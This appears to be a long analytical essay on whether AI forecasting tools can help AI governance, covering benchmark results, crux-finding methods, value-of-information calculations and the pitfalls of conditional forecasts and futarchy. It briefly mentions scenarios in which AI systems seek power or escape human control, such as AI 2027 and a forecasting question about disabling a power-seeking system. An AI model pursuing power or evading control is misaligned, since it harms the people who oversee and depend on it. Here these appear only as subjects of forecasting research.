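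The best AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters on questions of this kind. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The winning system's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and professionals still score slightly higher than AI systems in Metaculus's tests. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier the professionals had led by about 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*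 (2026) likewise could not distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

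### Scenarios and public evidence are harder to check

The other two tools that Forethought sketches can handle vaguer questions. In its scenario planner, AI systems would play companies and agencies, and another model, the "game master", would determine the results of their choices. The user could also ask what would have happened under a different policy. The startup Mantic already sells a related service, giving a large American company likely scenarios for the regulation of its industry, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

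A scenario planner might report that a developer sued over the approval rule in 80% of 400 runs. The standard error would be only two percentage points, but it measures the precision of the simulated rate, not how close that rate is to the real chance of a lawsuit. If the game master makes companies sue too readily, the real chance could be 40%, and running the simulation ten thousand times would shrink the standard error without correcting the bias. Forethought warns that bias in the game master would contaminate everything that follows from its judgments.

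If the planner handled enough similar questions, anyone could check its 80% estimate against real lawsuits. The rest of its output is much harder to check, such as its claim that an early court ruling would decide whether the rule survives. Real events will differ from every simulated run in some details, so someone has to decide which differences matter, and for a scenario about 2030 that can't begin until then. Forethought suggests running the tool on past situations, comparing its results with good forecasts and watching how the parts that resolve early turn out. It admits that none of this fully shows whether a scenario describes real causes or is just a coherent story. A planner could still be useful even if its probabilities are wrong, because it could show officials possibilities they had missed.

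Forethought's third tool would look for the incentives behind public statements by comparing each news story with a database of facts and guesses about people and organisations. If an AI company endorses the approval rule, it may believe that training runs are dangerous, or it may want to burden smaller competitors. Unlike most news coverage, the tool could describe both explanations and the evidence for each.

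It would be difficult to learn which explanation was right, since the company might never reveal its motives and might have more than one. Forethought suggests using such explanations to make predictions. If the company wants to burden competitors, it should be more likely to oppose an amendment that exempts small developers. Suppose the chance that it opposes the amendment is 80% if it wants to burden competitors and 40% if it is worried about safety, and an analyst starts by considering the two motives equally likely. If the company opposes the amendment, the probability that it wants to burden competitors rises from 50% to 67%. That is some progress, but it depends on the 80% and the 40%, which are guesses about how companies behave. Companies that know about the tool could also choose their public statements with it in mind.

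### Where the record runs out

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blog Astral Codex Ten describes trying FutureSearch's forecaster on a project to end respiratory infections. In five minutes, the system estimated a 7% chance of halving the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. Its reasons were sensible: more than 200 viruses cause colds, people might not keep using nasal sprays for a mild illness, and nobody measures the rate of colds well. But the forecast can't be checked until 2040, and even then one result would show little about the system's accuracy.

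Nearly all the evidence about AI forecasters comes from questions that resolved within months. The Metaculus Cup has a horizon of about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the benchmark's resolved questions are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. A forecaster at Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgment still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, though nobody has been able to test this rigorously. People's forecasts also become less accurate at longer horizons. A 2015 study found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

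Rare events barely affect these records, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. FutureSearch planned to remove questions that a simple forecaster put below 2% or above 98%, because it considered them trivial. It kept them in the end because there were so few. Removing such questions makes sense for a forecasting test, but a 1% yearly chance of a severe AI-assisted attack would be one of the most important numbers a government could have.

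Whether these tools can answer questions without comparable cases is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute argues that questions from prediction markets often need judgment about novel, one-off events, and in July 2026 an AI system ranked above superforecasters on these questions for the first time. Dominus (2026) replies in *The Copier Line* that systems receive the current market price in this part of the test. None of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark clearly beat that price after Dominus adjusted for the number of comparisons. A system can therefore do well on a novel question partly by staying close to the market price. An official with a new question about AI policy may have no market to consult.

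Governance also needs conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The staff thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions but expected gradual improvement.

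Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead an official about what a policy does. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an alarming year for AI, and Congress has a 60% chance of passing the approval rule in an alarming year and a 10% chance in a calm one. Suppose the rule cuts the chance of a severe accident in the following year by a third, from 15% to 10% after an alarming year and from 3% to 2% after a calm one. The correct conditional forecasts are then a 6.8% chance of an accident if the rule passes and 4.2% if it doesn't. The rule appears to make accidents more likely because Congress is more likely to pass it when the danger is already high.

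An official could avoid the mistake by asking for separate forecasts for alarming and calm years, since the rule lowers the risk in both. An AI system could split the question by many more variables than people would have patience for. But the result may still be wrong if the list omits an important variable, and nobody can rerun a real year without the rule to check. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on.

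### Forecasts about AI itself

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build a record on them. So far that record isn't encouraging. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. One failure it lists is from summer 2026, when they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems (famous open problems in mathematics) that year. The Forecasting Research Institute also concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress.

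Some experts see less of a problem. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and AI results are closely related. If ten forecasts all assume that progress will slow down and it doesn't, all ten will be wrong because of a single mistake. This defence gets weaker each time forecasters miss in the same direction. The other explanation is that AI is an unusual field, in which extrapolating from a theory about what more computing power will do works better than starting from past cases and adjusting slightly. If so, Metaculus's advice to put extra weight on the status quo would be bad for AI questions, though still good for most topics.

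Telling a system to expect faster progress isn't enough to correct the bias. Institute staff said that an AI forecaster asked to adopt the views of people who expect very rapid progress gives higher numbers on every AI question without working out what those views imply. The bias matters for the approval rule because the benefit of a six-month delay depends on what AI systems would do in those six months. A tool could be right about the lawsuit, the vote in Congress and the size of the regulator's budget, and still mislead an official because it underestimated AI progress.

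Expertise has not clearly helped either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups had disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from AI, and their similar accuracy on these shorter-term questions gives little reason to prefer either group's view.

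### Is an AI forecaster narrow?

"Narrow" can describe a system's training, output or use, and these senses are easy to confuse. A system has narrow training if it learned only from data about its own task. It has narrow output if it returns only one kind of answer, such as a probability. It has narrow use if people consult it for a limited purpose and make the decision themselves. A forecaster built on a general language model does not look narrow in the way AlphaGo does.

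Today's leading AI forecasters mostly rely on the same general models as ChatGPT and Claude, so their training is not narrow. Astral Codex Ten estimates that those general models are only about six months behind the specialised systems at forecasting. The specialised part is the scaffold around the model, which can't forecast anything without a capable model but still makes a difference. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* (2026) concludes that the choice of scaffold matters much more when everyone is using frontier models.

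Premise 2 of the five-premise argument is about what the tools return, so the argument requires only that their output be narrow. The premise needs correcting, because the tools also answer badly specified questions. It is still true that people have good evidence for the tools' answers only when the questions are precise and resolve soon. This weaker claim is enough to cause difficulty for a government that wants to use the tools on the approval rule, but it doesn't settle whether the tools are bad at other questions or just untested on them.

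Aguirre's wider case for tools concerns which systems people build, so narrow output is not enough to support it. If the best forecasting tools always run on the newest general models, governments that depend on those tools will have a reason to want more such models. Aguirre's supporters could reply that existing models may be good enough. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, already made useful forecasts in FutureSearch's test.

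How much officials defer to a forecasting tool depends mostly on whether they use it narrowly, which the tool's design can't guarantee. An official could request the chance of a severe accident under each of fifty possible rules and adopt the rule with the lowest. The tool would have returned only probabilities, but in practice they would have determined the policy. Some systems can now also write their own questions about the future, according to Hürriyet Daily News. An official who lets the system write the questions too has handed over much of the judgment about what matters, even without asking it for advice.

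## Breaking an open question into resolvable ones

Someone has to write the questions before a forecasting tool can help an official. According to Premise 3, nobody can specify the decisive questions of AI governance precisely without losing what matters. The case against this premise starts with the reasons people disagree. Suppose two officials disagree about whether to require approval before training because one thinks models become dangerous during training and the other thinks the danger begins at release. Events over the next few years could change either official's mind, and a forecaster can estimate how likely those events are.

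A subquestion whose answer would change someone's view of the main question is called a crux. If a decomposition finds the cruxes and gives them criteria and dates, it may not need to cover everything else in the open question. For example, an official who would oppose permits if each one took a year needs to know how fast the regulator will work. A list that includes that question could be enough, even if it is otherwise incomplete. The official still makes the decision, and a general advisor would need the same facts to give good advice.

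All of this depends on whether people can find good cruxes, which forecasting researchers have only recently begun to measure.

### From an interview to a tree

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe trying it on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts on this same question too unreliable for policy.

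They interviewed 24 people for about an hour each: 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. The interviewer first asked for the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. The interviewee then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, usually 2030, and that would greatly raise their first estimate. The interviewee chose the best event, added detail, and gave a new probability of extinction, assuming the event had happened. The interviewee then did the same for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. The resulting sequence of events and probabilities is called a conditional tree. To encourage useful answers, the institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

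Most of the events were still too vague to resolve, so a team of question writers made them precise. One interviewee had described AI systems locking many people out of some administrative part of their lives, followed by an inadequate response. The finished question resolves "yes" if any of five things happens in some country by 2030, such as AI systems stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from voting in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. Anyone can check those outcomes, but the question no longer covers the inadequate response, which was part of the interviewee's worry. The writers also adjusted thresholds to avoid events that were almost certain or almost impossible, because people learn little from an answer they already expected.

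The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the event in each question was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions and about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist.

Forecasters often contradicted themselves. Someone might put the chance of extinction at 1%, the chance of some event at 20%, and the chance of extinction if that event happens at 10%. The chance of both happening is then 2%, which is more than their 1% for extinction overall. The survey software checked for this mistake and prompted people to revise their answers.

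### How much an answer is worth

The institute ranks cruxes by their value of information, which is how far someone expects the answer to shift their belief about the main question. Let p be the person's current probability for the main event, q the probability that the crux resolves "yes", and p₁ and p₀ the probabilities they would give the main event after a "yes" and a "no". Uncertainty is measured by entropy, which for a probability x is

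H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x).

Entropy is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. The value of information is the expected fall in entropy:

VOI = H(p) − q·H(p₁) − (1 − q)·H(p₀).

Suppose an official gives a 10% chance to an AI accident that kills at least 1,000 people before 2035. The crux is whether, by the end of 2028, a model that its developer has not released causes at least $100 million in damage outside the company. The official thinks this damage is 20% likely, and would raise the estimate for the deadly accident to 30% if the damage occurred and lower it to 5% if it didn't. These estimates are consistent, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

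The official's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is now 0.469 bits. It would be 0.881 bits after a "yes" and 0.286 after a "no", for an average of 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.405. Resolving the crux would therefore reduce the official's uncertainty by about 0.064 bits on average, or 13.6%.

Appendix 4 of the institute's report defines the measure differently, as the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new belief and the old one. If the new probability is p′, the divergence is

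p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

In the example it is 0.222 bits after a "yes" and 0.024 after a "no". The weighted average, 0.2 × 0.222 + 0.8 × 0.024, is again 0.064. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) prove in *CruxBench* that the two definitions always have the same average.

The divergence and the fall in entropy don't agree for each answer separately, although a footnote in the institute's report suggests they do. After a "yes", the official's entropy rises from 0.469 to 0.881, because 30% is closer to an even chance than 10% is. The official has learned something important but become less certain, so the divergence is positive while the fall in entropy is negative.

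People who start out nearly certain have little left to learn. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.25% has only 0.025 bits of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide a crux's value of information by the person's starting uncertainty, or entropy, and report the result as a percentage of the maximum. A crux scores 100% only if its answer would settle the main question.

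This measures the effect on beliefs, which can differ from the effect on a decision. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of an accident is above 4%, the official would take it whatever the answer to the crux was, even though the crux would still be worth 0.064 bits.

### What the first study found

The institute compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher with the superforecasters than any of the ten platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = .10).

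The comparison isn't entirely even. The 13 questions were selected from the 75, most of them partly for high ratings in the quick first round, while the ten platform questions were chosen for popularity. People on those platforms also weren't trying to write questions informative about extinction.

Here are some of the scores, as percentages of the maximum. The experts were a separate group of 11 people who were worried about AI, and only four to six of them rated each question.

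| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI systems kill over a million people and the response barely reduces the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems lock many people out of their money, voting, travel or other parts of life | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers have to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and well aligned according to tests and experts | 0.37% | 14.71% |
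| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence (platform question) | 0.28% | not asked |
| By 2040, AI matches graduate students in a two-hour exam (platform question) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters' best question, whether AI had killed over a million people and the world had responded badly, reached 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. By their own estimates, learning the answer would still leave about 94% of their uncertainty about extinction. The experts' best question reached 14.71%, but nobody will know the answer until 2070.

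The last row is the Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that Narayanan and Kapoor considered too watered down for policy. The superforecasters also learned little from it, but it ranked third among the main survey's 13 questions for the experts. The same question can therefore be informative to one group and not to another. The superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, mostly wanted to see concrete harm. The experts, who averaged about 17%, cared more about whether developers had learned to align advanced systems.

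With so few people, one answer could change a result. Most of the 3.55% for the question about AI systems locking people out came from one superforecaster, who gave that event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Those numbers give 25% of the maximum under the formula above, as the institute reports. The other seven people averaged about 0.5%. If that figure replaced the 3.55%, the ninefold advantage for questions resolving by 2030 would fall to about sixfold.

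Several cruxes together can shift beliefs more than one can. Seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four of their most informative questions. They would think extinction about 11 times as likely as before if all four events happened, and about 0.3 times as likely if none did.

### Predicting one's own change of mind

All of these scores come from people's predictions of how they would react to news. They are good evidence of what people currently think matters, which is useful in a dispute. If two officials both say that an accident during training would change their minds, the chance of such an accident is worth forecasting even if they disagree about everything else. If neither can name an event that would change their mind, more forecasts are unlikely to help them agree.

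The scores can't show that anyone would react as predicted, and people's predictions weren't very stable. The superforecasters rated most of the questions twice, about two months apart, spending a minute the first time and about 20 minutes the second. For questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between the two ratings was only 0.03. Some of the wording changed between rounds, and the second ratings were more considered, but a ranking that depends so heavily on when and how someone asks isn't much of a guide. For the later questions, the correlation was 0.99, though one person's extreme rating in both rounds may account for much of that.

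A high score also doesn't mean the predicted change of mind would be correct. The official in the worked example would raise the chance of a deadly accident to 30% after a damaging incident during training. If such incidents are a poor guide to deadly accidents, the official would still gain 0.064 bits by the formula but end up further from the truth. The experiment has no outcomes yet that could reveal such a mistake. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once questions start to resolve in 2030. That would show whether the participants update as they said they would, but not whether they were right about extinction.

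People also change their minds for reasons they never listed. Between the main survey in July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024, one superforecaster raised their estimated probability of extinction from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another from 1% to 4.2%. None of the questions had a deadline in that period. The researchers suggest that recent events, or thinking through scenarios, may have caused the changes.

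### Getting AI systems to find the cruxes

Conditional trees take a lot of work to build. The first study required more than 20 interviews and a team of writers, and the experts were much less willing to rate questions than to suggest them. The study proposed using language models for some of the work, and researchers have since tested several ways for AI systems to find cruxes themselves.

FutureSearch tried decomposition on questions that were already resolvable. Bosse and colleagues took 500 of the questions that the company's AI agents had generated and had an agent write three to five subquestions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to forecast the original questions. With the subquestions, Gemini's Brier score improved from 0.141 (95% confidence interval 0.122–0.161) to 0.132 (0.115–0.149). The intervals overlap a lot, but the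 forecasts with subquestions did better in 94.4% of 10,000 random resamples of the data, so the improvement is probably real.

The score improved because calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008. Refinement, or how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083. If the subquestions had mainly supplied new information, refinement should have gone up. They may instead have made the model less overconfident.

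Other explanations are possible. The agents researched the subquestions two days after the original questions, so they may have found newer evidence. The subquestions also gave the model more research, and the experiment did not test whether the same extra effort on the original questions would have helped as much.

CruxBench, published in September 2026, tests whether AI systems can choose good cruxes. Dai and colleagues took 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and proposed one crux that should resolve within a 30-day window. Another AI system determined whether and when the crux had resolved. The score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the market's average price in the 24 hours before the crux resolved and its average in the 24 hours after. A crux that could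 not be resolved scored zero.

The results, in bits, with an equivalent change in price for a market that starts at 50%, were:

| | Average score | Equivalent change from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model | 0.016 | to about 57% |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 | to about 55% |
| The largest price change in the window, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | to about 71% |

Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. All the models scored far below the hindsight score, though no forecaster could reach it, since some large price changes are noise or complete surprises. The models' scores rose with their general capability (a correlation of 0.90), so newer ones may do better. The benchmark could not fairly test the latest models because it used past events.

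The wording of a question greatly affected its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one market was on whether any of them would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated the question of whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect. DeepSeek-V3.1's question was nearly the same, but also required the suspect to be charged. The police arrested two people on 25 October, the price moved, and the first crux scored 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, when the market had already reacted, and the second scored 0.002 bits. An official who chooses the wrong criterion for a good question could likewise get the answer too late to learn much from it.

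Market prices are better evidence than people's predictions of their own reactions, because traders actually changed their beliefs. But a price can move for reasons unrelated to the crux, so Dai and colleagues also told other AI forecasters what each crux was and how it had resolved. Cruxes from Claude Opus 4.6 improved those forecasters' average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. GPT-5.4's cruxes scored almost as well on market movement but helped the forecasters much less. Many of the GPT-5.4 cruxes that coincided with large price movements were about public announcements rather than concrete actions, which is a reason for caution in judging AI policy by what companies and politicians announce.

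A third study, *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, October 2026), tests whether a model can identify what its own conclusions depend on. The researchers had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times, then compared every pair of forecasts and collected the factual questions on which the two disagreed. They also asked the model, before it had seen any forecasts, to predict which questions the forecasts would disagree on.

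For one game, the model predicted that free throws would be a crux, but one of the questions that actually divided its forecasts was how often Iowa State had forced turnovers in an earlier game.

To compare the two lists, the researchers grouped questions that meant roughly the same thing and counted the groups containing questions from both lists. These made up 13.4% of groups in basketball and 39.9% for 15 events on Metaculus. When the researchers kept the same groups but shuffled the labels showing which list each question came from, the figures rose to 39.2% and 70.9%. If the two lists were random samples from the same pool of questions, the real overlap would be close to the shuffled one. It is much lower, so the model was predicting different sorts of questions from the ones that divided its forecasts. Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast came closer to the shuffled figure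 in basketball and matched it on Metaculus, but one forecast still missed many of the cruxes.

This is a reason not to just ask an AI system for the cruxes of the approval rule. It might be better to have the system argue the case many times and see where its arguments diverge. But the study doesn't show that this would work. It used mostly small models, and on Metaculus the model that predicted the cruxes did not see the web searches behind the forecasts. It also counted all cruxes equally, so the ones the model missed may have been unimportant. Reber and colleagues did not test whether the cruxes they found help people decide, or study how to find the cruxes of an open-ended request, which has no single event to forecast.

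### Grading a story about the future

Open-ended views about AI often take the form of a story. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes how AI companies might automate their own research and how people might then lose control of the resulting AI. Nobody can give a Brier score to the whole story, but it contains many claims with dates. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, by mid-2025. The best published scores that summer were about 75%.

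In early 2026 the group graded the scenario's claims about 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative claims to be on track. At that rate, two years of the story would take about three. This estimate would help an official who found the scenario plausible and wanted to know how much time there was to pass a law.

The grading is much weaker evidence about the scenario's ending. Many people who doubt that AI will escape human control also expected better coding agents in 2025, so their arrival shouldn't change either side's mind much. Those early claims were easy to resolve but had a low value of information about the question that made the scenario famous. The group also graded its own work, and the qualitative claims left room for judgment.

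### The approval decision in five questions

A conditional tree needs a main question with an outcome, and "Should we require approval before training?" doesn't have one. The official has to choose an outcome to stand in for it, such as the accident in the worked example. After interviews with people on both sides, the official might end up with these five questions:

| | Resolvable question | What it would help the official judge |
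|---|---|---|
| 1 | By the end of 2028, will a federal agency attribute at least $100 million in damage outside a developer's company to a model the developer had not released? | Whether checks at release come too late |
| 2 | By the end of 2027, will a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations match the best score on a named hacking test from the start of that year? | Whether the size threshold would miss dangerous models |
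| 3 | If Congress enacts the approval rule, will the regulator decide at least 16 of its first 20 applications within 90 days? | How much delay permits would cause |
| 4 | If Congress enacts the approval rule, will an American developer start a training run above the threshold in another country within two years? | Whether the rule would move the risk abroad |
| 5 | If Congress instead lets courts block releases, will a judge rule on the first request within 14 days? | Whether the main alternative would act quickly enough |

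The answers to these questions could change a reasonable person's mind. A "yes" to the first would favour checks before release, and a "yes" to the second would suggest that training size is the wrong basis for a rule. Forecasts on the other three would let the official compare two possible laws before Congress passed either. But if only one of the laws passes, the questions about the other will never resolve, so nobody can score those forecasts.

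A question's rank depends heavily on the chosen outcome. The first question, the crux from the worked example, is worth 0.064 bits. Suppose the third is equally likely to go either way and would only move the official's estimate of a deadly accident from 10% to 9% or 11%. It is then worth about 0.0008 bits, roughly 80 times less. An official who kept only the top-ranked questions would drop it, even though it concerns delay, one of the rule's main drawbacks. The official therefore needs at least one more main question, about the rule's drawbacks, and a separate ranking for it.

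None of the five questions covers the following:

- how many months of delay a given reduction in the risk of an accident is worth;
- how far the rule itself would reduce that risk, which even accurate conditional forecasts can misrepresent;
- whether some third measure would be better than both permits and court orders;
- how much power over private companies a regulator ought to have.

More questions could narrow the second gap, and more interviews might turn up an option for the third. The first and last gaps are partly about what people value, and no event would settle them. This example supports premise 3 if the premise means that decomposition always loses something that matters. But an official could reasonably change sides after learning the answer to the first or second question alone, so the example counts against the premise if it means that what remains is too little to help with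 the decision.

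## What decomposition leaves out

An official who breaks a decision into resolvable questions can often fill a gap by adding another question. Premise 3 is most convincing where more questions of the same kind would not help, as with the effect of the policy itself.

### What accompanies a policy

Governments adopt policies for reasons, so the cases in which they adopt one differ from the others in more than the policy itself. Conditional forecasts could therefore make the approval rule appear to cause accidents that it was helping to prevent.

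Export controls on AI chips could mislead an official in the same way. Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be high or low in a given year, and the government responds to it as follows:

| | High danger | Low danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the government adopts controls | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of a serious incident with controls | 30% | 5% |
| Risk of a serious incident without controls | 40% | 10% |

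Of the years with controls, 80% are high-danger years, so an incident follows in 25% of them (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5%). Only 20% of the years without controls are high-danger years, so an incident follows in 16% of them (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%). Controls seem to add nine percentage points of risk, although they reduce the risk at both levels of danger.

To find the real effect, the official has to keep the mix of high and low danger the same on both sides of the comparison. The risk would average 17.5% if the government adopted controls every year and 25% if it never did. Statisticians write the misleading figure as P(incident | controls) and the useful one as P(incident | do(controls)), where "do" means someone imposes the controls whatever the circumstances.

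Better forecasters would not fix this. Incidents happen in 25% of years with controls, so a forecaster who reported 17.5% for those years would have an expected Brier score worse by (0.25 − 0.175)², or about 0.006, than one who reported 25%. Forecasters score better by reporting the number that misleads the official, so a good record on conditional questions is weak evidence that a tool can estimate the effects of policies.

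The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2022) gives a real example in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. A market that year put the chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and its prices implied 5.4% if NATO did not. The obvious explanation for the gap is that NATO and Russian planes might clash, and Dynomight thought it was probably right. But a declaration could also have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to send tanks next, and the prices did not show which explanation was correct.

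### When the forecasts make the decision

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that decision-makers consult market forecasts of what would happen under each option. He later named the government version "futarchy". In its strongest form, the government follows the prices, and traders get their money back on any option it rejects. The level of danger could then affect the choice only through the prices, which might seem to solve the problem.

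In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight uses two coins to argue that conditional prediction markets can favour the worse option. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the more expensive contracts and pay $1 per contract if it lands heads. Coin A is slightly better, but suppose traders will find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes. Someone who buys a B contract at price x gains 1 − x if B always lands heads and otherwise gets a refund, because B won't be flipped. The expected profit is 0.59 × (1 − x), which is positive at any price below $1, so traders should pay far more for B than for A.

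*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts how Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, then ran this market. Traders bid coin B well above coin A. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that such prices are biased, but blames the order of events, in which traders set prices, new information arrives, and then someone decides. He would hold a market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. For export controls, that would mean ignoring January's forecasts if the ministry expected new intelligence in March. The official would get sounder forecasts in April, but would have less time to prepare.

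Forecasters can also have a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. Earlier forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to report agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays experts for improving on earlier forecasts, and can score only the investment it makes. If the expert is honest, the company picks wind and the expert earns nothing, because the wind forecast needed no correction. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which the expert thinks is the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

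Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are always the best policy in such a market only if the decision-maker has some chance of choosing every option and divides each score by the chance of the option chosen. A government with a 5% chance of declining controls would multiply the scores for that option by 20, and since 5% × 20 = 1, forecasts about it would count fully on average. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that the decision-maker must then sometimes take an action that looks worse, and that small probabilities make payments erratic and potentially very large.

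Forecasters may be less tempted to lie in practice. In most of the simulations in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022), learning agents reported much the same forecasts whether or not the decision-maker randomised. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) shows that, under some technical conditions, forecasters can have an incentive to report honestly even if the decision-maker doesn't randomise, provided they report simultaneously and can't see one another's reports.

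Chen and colleagues also found that a decision-maker can avoid randomising by asking a single expert for a recommendation. A company that wants profit could pay the expert a share of it, so the expert would gain by recommending the more profitable option. This arrangement is closer to what a general advisor does, but it requires a measurable result and a statement of how much the decision-maker values each outcome, and the approval decision has neither.

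### Repairs and their costs

The most reliable fix is to decide at random in a small share of cases. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 20, the bets count and the government decides by tossing a coin. Otherwise, traders get their money back and the government decides however it likes, perhaps by looking at the prices. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on the danger, good forecasters would give the causal figures of 17.5% and 25%.

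In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes a less disruptive version, in which the government randomly rejects about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted, so it never has to adopt a policy it didn't want. A commenter asked whether the forecasts would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random. In the export-control example, they would. Random rejections would be so rare that the risk across all years without controls would rise only from 16% to 16.9%, and controls would still look harmful. But in years when the government wanted controls and randomly rejected them, the risk would be 34%, compared with 25% when the controls went ahead, which correctly shows that controls help.

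Even so, a government that wanted ten such measures a decade would randomly reject one about every twenty years, and few ministers would leave any of those decisions to chance. Regulators could more easily randomise smaller choices, such as which permit applicants receive an extra inspection. The results would help with forecasts about inspections, but not with deciding whether to have permits.

Another fix is to condition the forecasts on what the decision-maker knows. Hanson points out that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision depends on information that the prices lack. He would let insiders trade or reveal their information to everyone. In the example, forecasters who knew the level of danger would give figures that favour controls at either level. A ministry could give its classified briefings to a private forecasting tool, but hardly to a public market.

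But officials can't always say what influenced them, and they may condition on the wrong things. They need to condition on whatever affects both the decision and the outcome, but not on anything the policy itself changes. If controls anger a rival and the anger makes incidents more likely, comparing only years with an angry rival would hide some of the harm. Hanson thinks selection rarely reverses the advice, but precautions seem especially vulnerable to this because governments tend to take them when they are worried.

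An official could instead forecast the mechanism one step at a time: how far controls reduce a rival's chip supply, how much the shortage delays its training runs, and how much the delay reduces the risk of an incident. Customs records might help with the first step and engineers with the second, but the last step has the least evidence. Each step still needs a causal estimate, and errors compound. If each of the three estimates could be too high by a factor of 1.5, their product could be too high by a factor of about 3.4.

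### A test on five policy changes

In one small test, AI systems made useful predictions about what follows a policy. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied a feature of the Chinese social network Weibo that lets users attach corrections to posts. Weibo changed its rules five times between 2023 and 2025, for instance by paying contributors 5 to 50 yuan for eligible approved corrections.

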